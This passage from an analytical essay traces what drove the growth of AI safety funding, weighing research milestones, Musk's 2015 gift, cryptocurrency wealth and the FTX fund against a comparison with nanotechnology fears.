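Campos and Schiff give research results more of the credit. They write that the field grew steadily from a small circle of private donors, especially as DeepMind, OpenAI and the discoveries of the 2010s drew attention to AI. The dates fit this account, but they also fit the others. AlexNet, the Atari program, *Superintelligence*, the Puerto Rico conference and AlphaGo all fall within three and a half years, and estimates of the field's spending start only in 2014. The same rising figures would follow any cause at work between 2012 and 2015.

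The arguments about AI risk had also helped to produce advances in AI. Campos and Schiff recount that Yudkowsky, who had been warning about AI for years, introduced DeepMind's founders to Thiel, who became the company's first investor. DeepMind then built the Atari program and AlphaGo. The company might well have found money elsewhere, but its successes and those warnings are not fully separate explanations for why people came to worry about AI.

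Several of these causes influenced Musk. He invested in DeepMind before Google bought it in early 2014, and said that year that he had done so to keep an eye on AI, not for the return. In August he publicly recommended *Superintelligence*. By the time he made his gift in January 2015, he had seen the technology as an investor, read the theory and watched the researchers meet. The dates don't show which of these mattered most.

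Cryptocurrency wealth, rather than progress in AI, drove some of the changes in funding. MIRI's donations rose two and a half times between 2016 and 2017, the year after AlphaGo, but Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* attributes a number of the gifts to people who had become rich when cryptocurrency prices soared. In 2022, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, and its charitable fund shut down after giving about $32 million to AI safety in roughly six months.

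Later results seem to have brought in few new donors. In the version of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* posted on the forum LessWrong, Manifund's compiler remarks that the big funders, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, had been in the field for a long time, and that AI's recent prominence had not yet brought in much money from new donors. So even ChatGPT, which changed what hundreds of millions of people knew about AI, mainly led people already concerned about AI risk to give more. The largest of these donors is Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and the main source of Open Philanthropy's money.

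Nanotechnology offers a rough comparison, because frightening arguments about its dangers also reached a wide public. *Engines of Creation* found many readers, Joy's essay caused a stir in 2000, and Michael Crichton's 2002 thriller about swarms of nanobots, *Prey*, was a bestseller. But no donor gave $10 million to make molecular manufacturing safe. Nobody had built anything like an assembler, and a Nobel laureate was telling the public that nobody ever would. When Musk made his gift, AI had working systems, and its best-known researchers were willing to sign a letter about safety. Either difference might explain why AI got the money.
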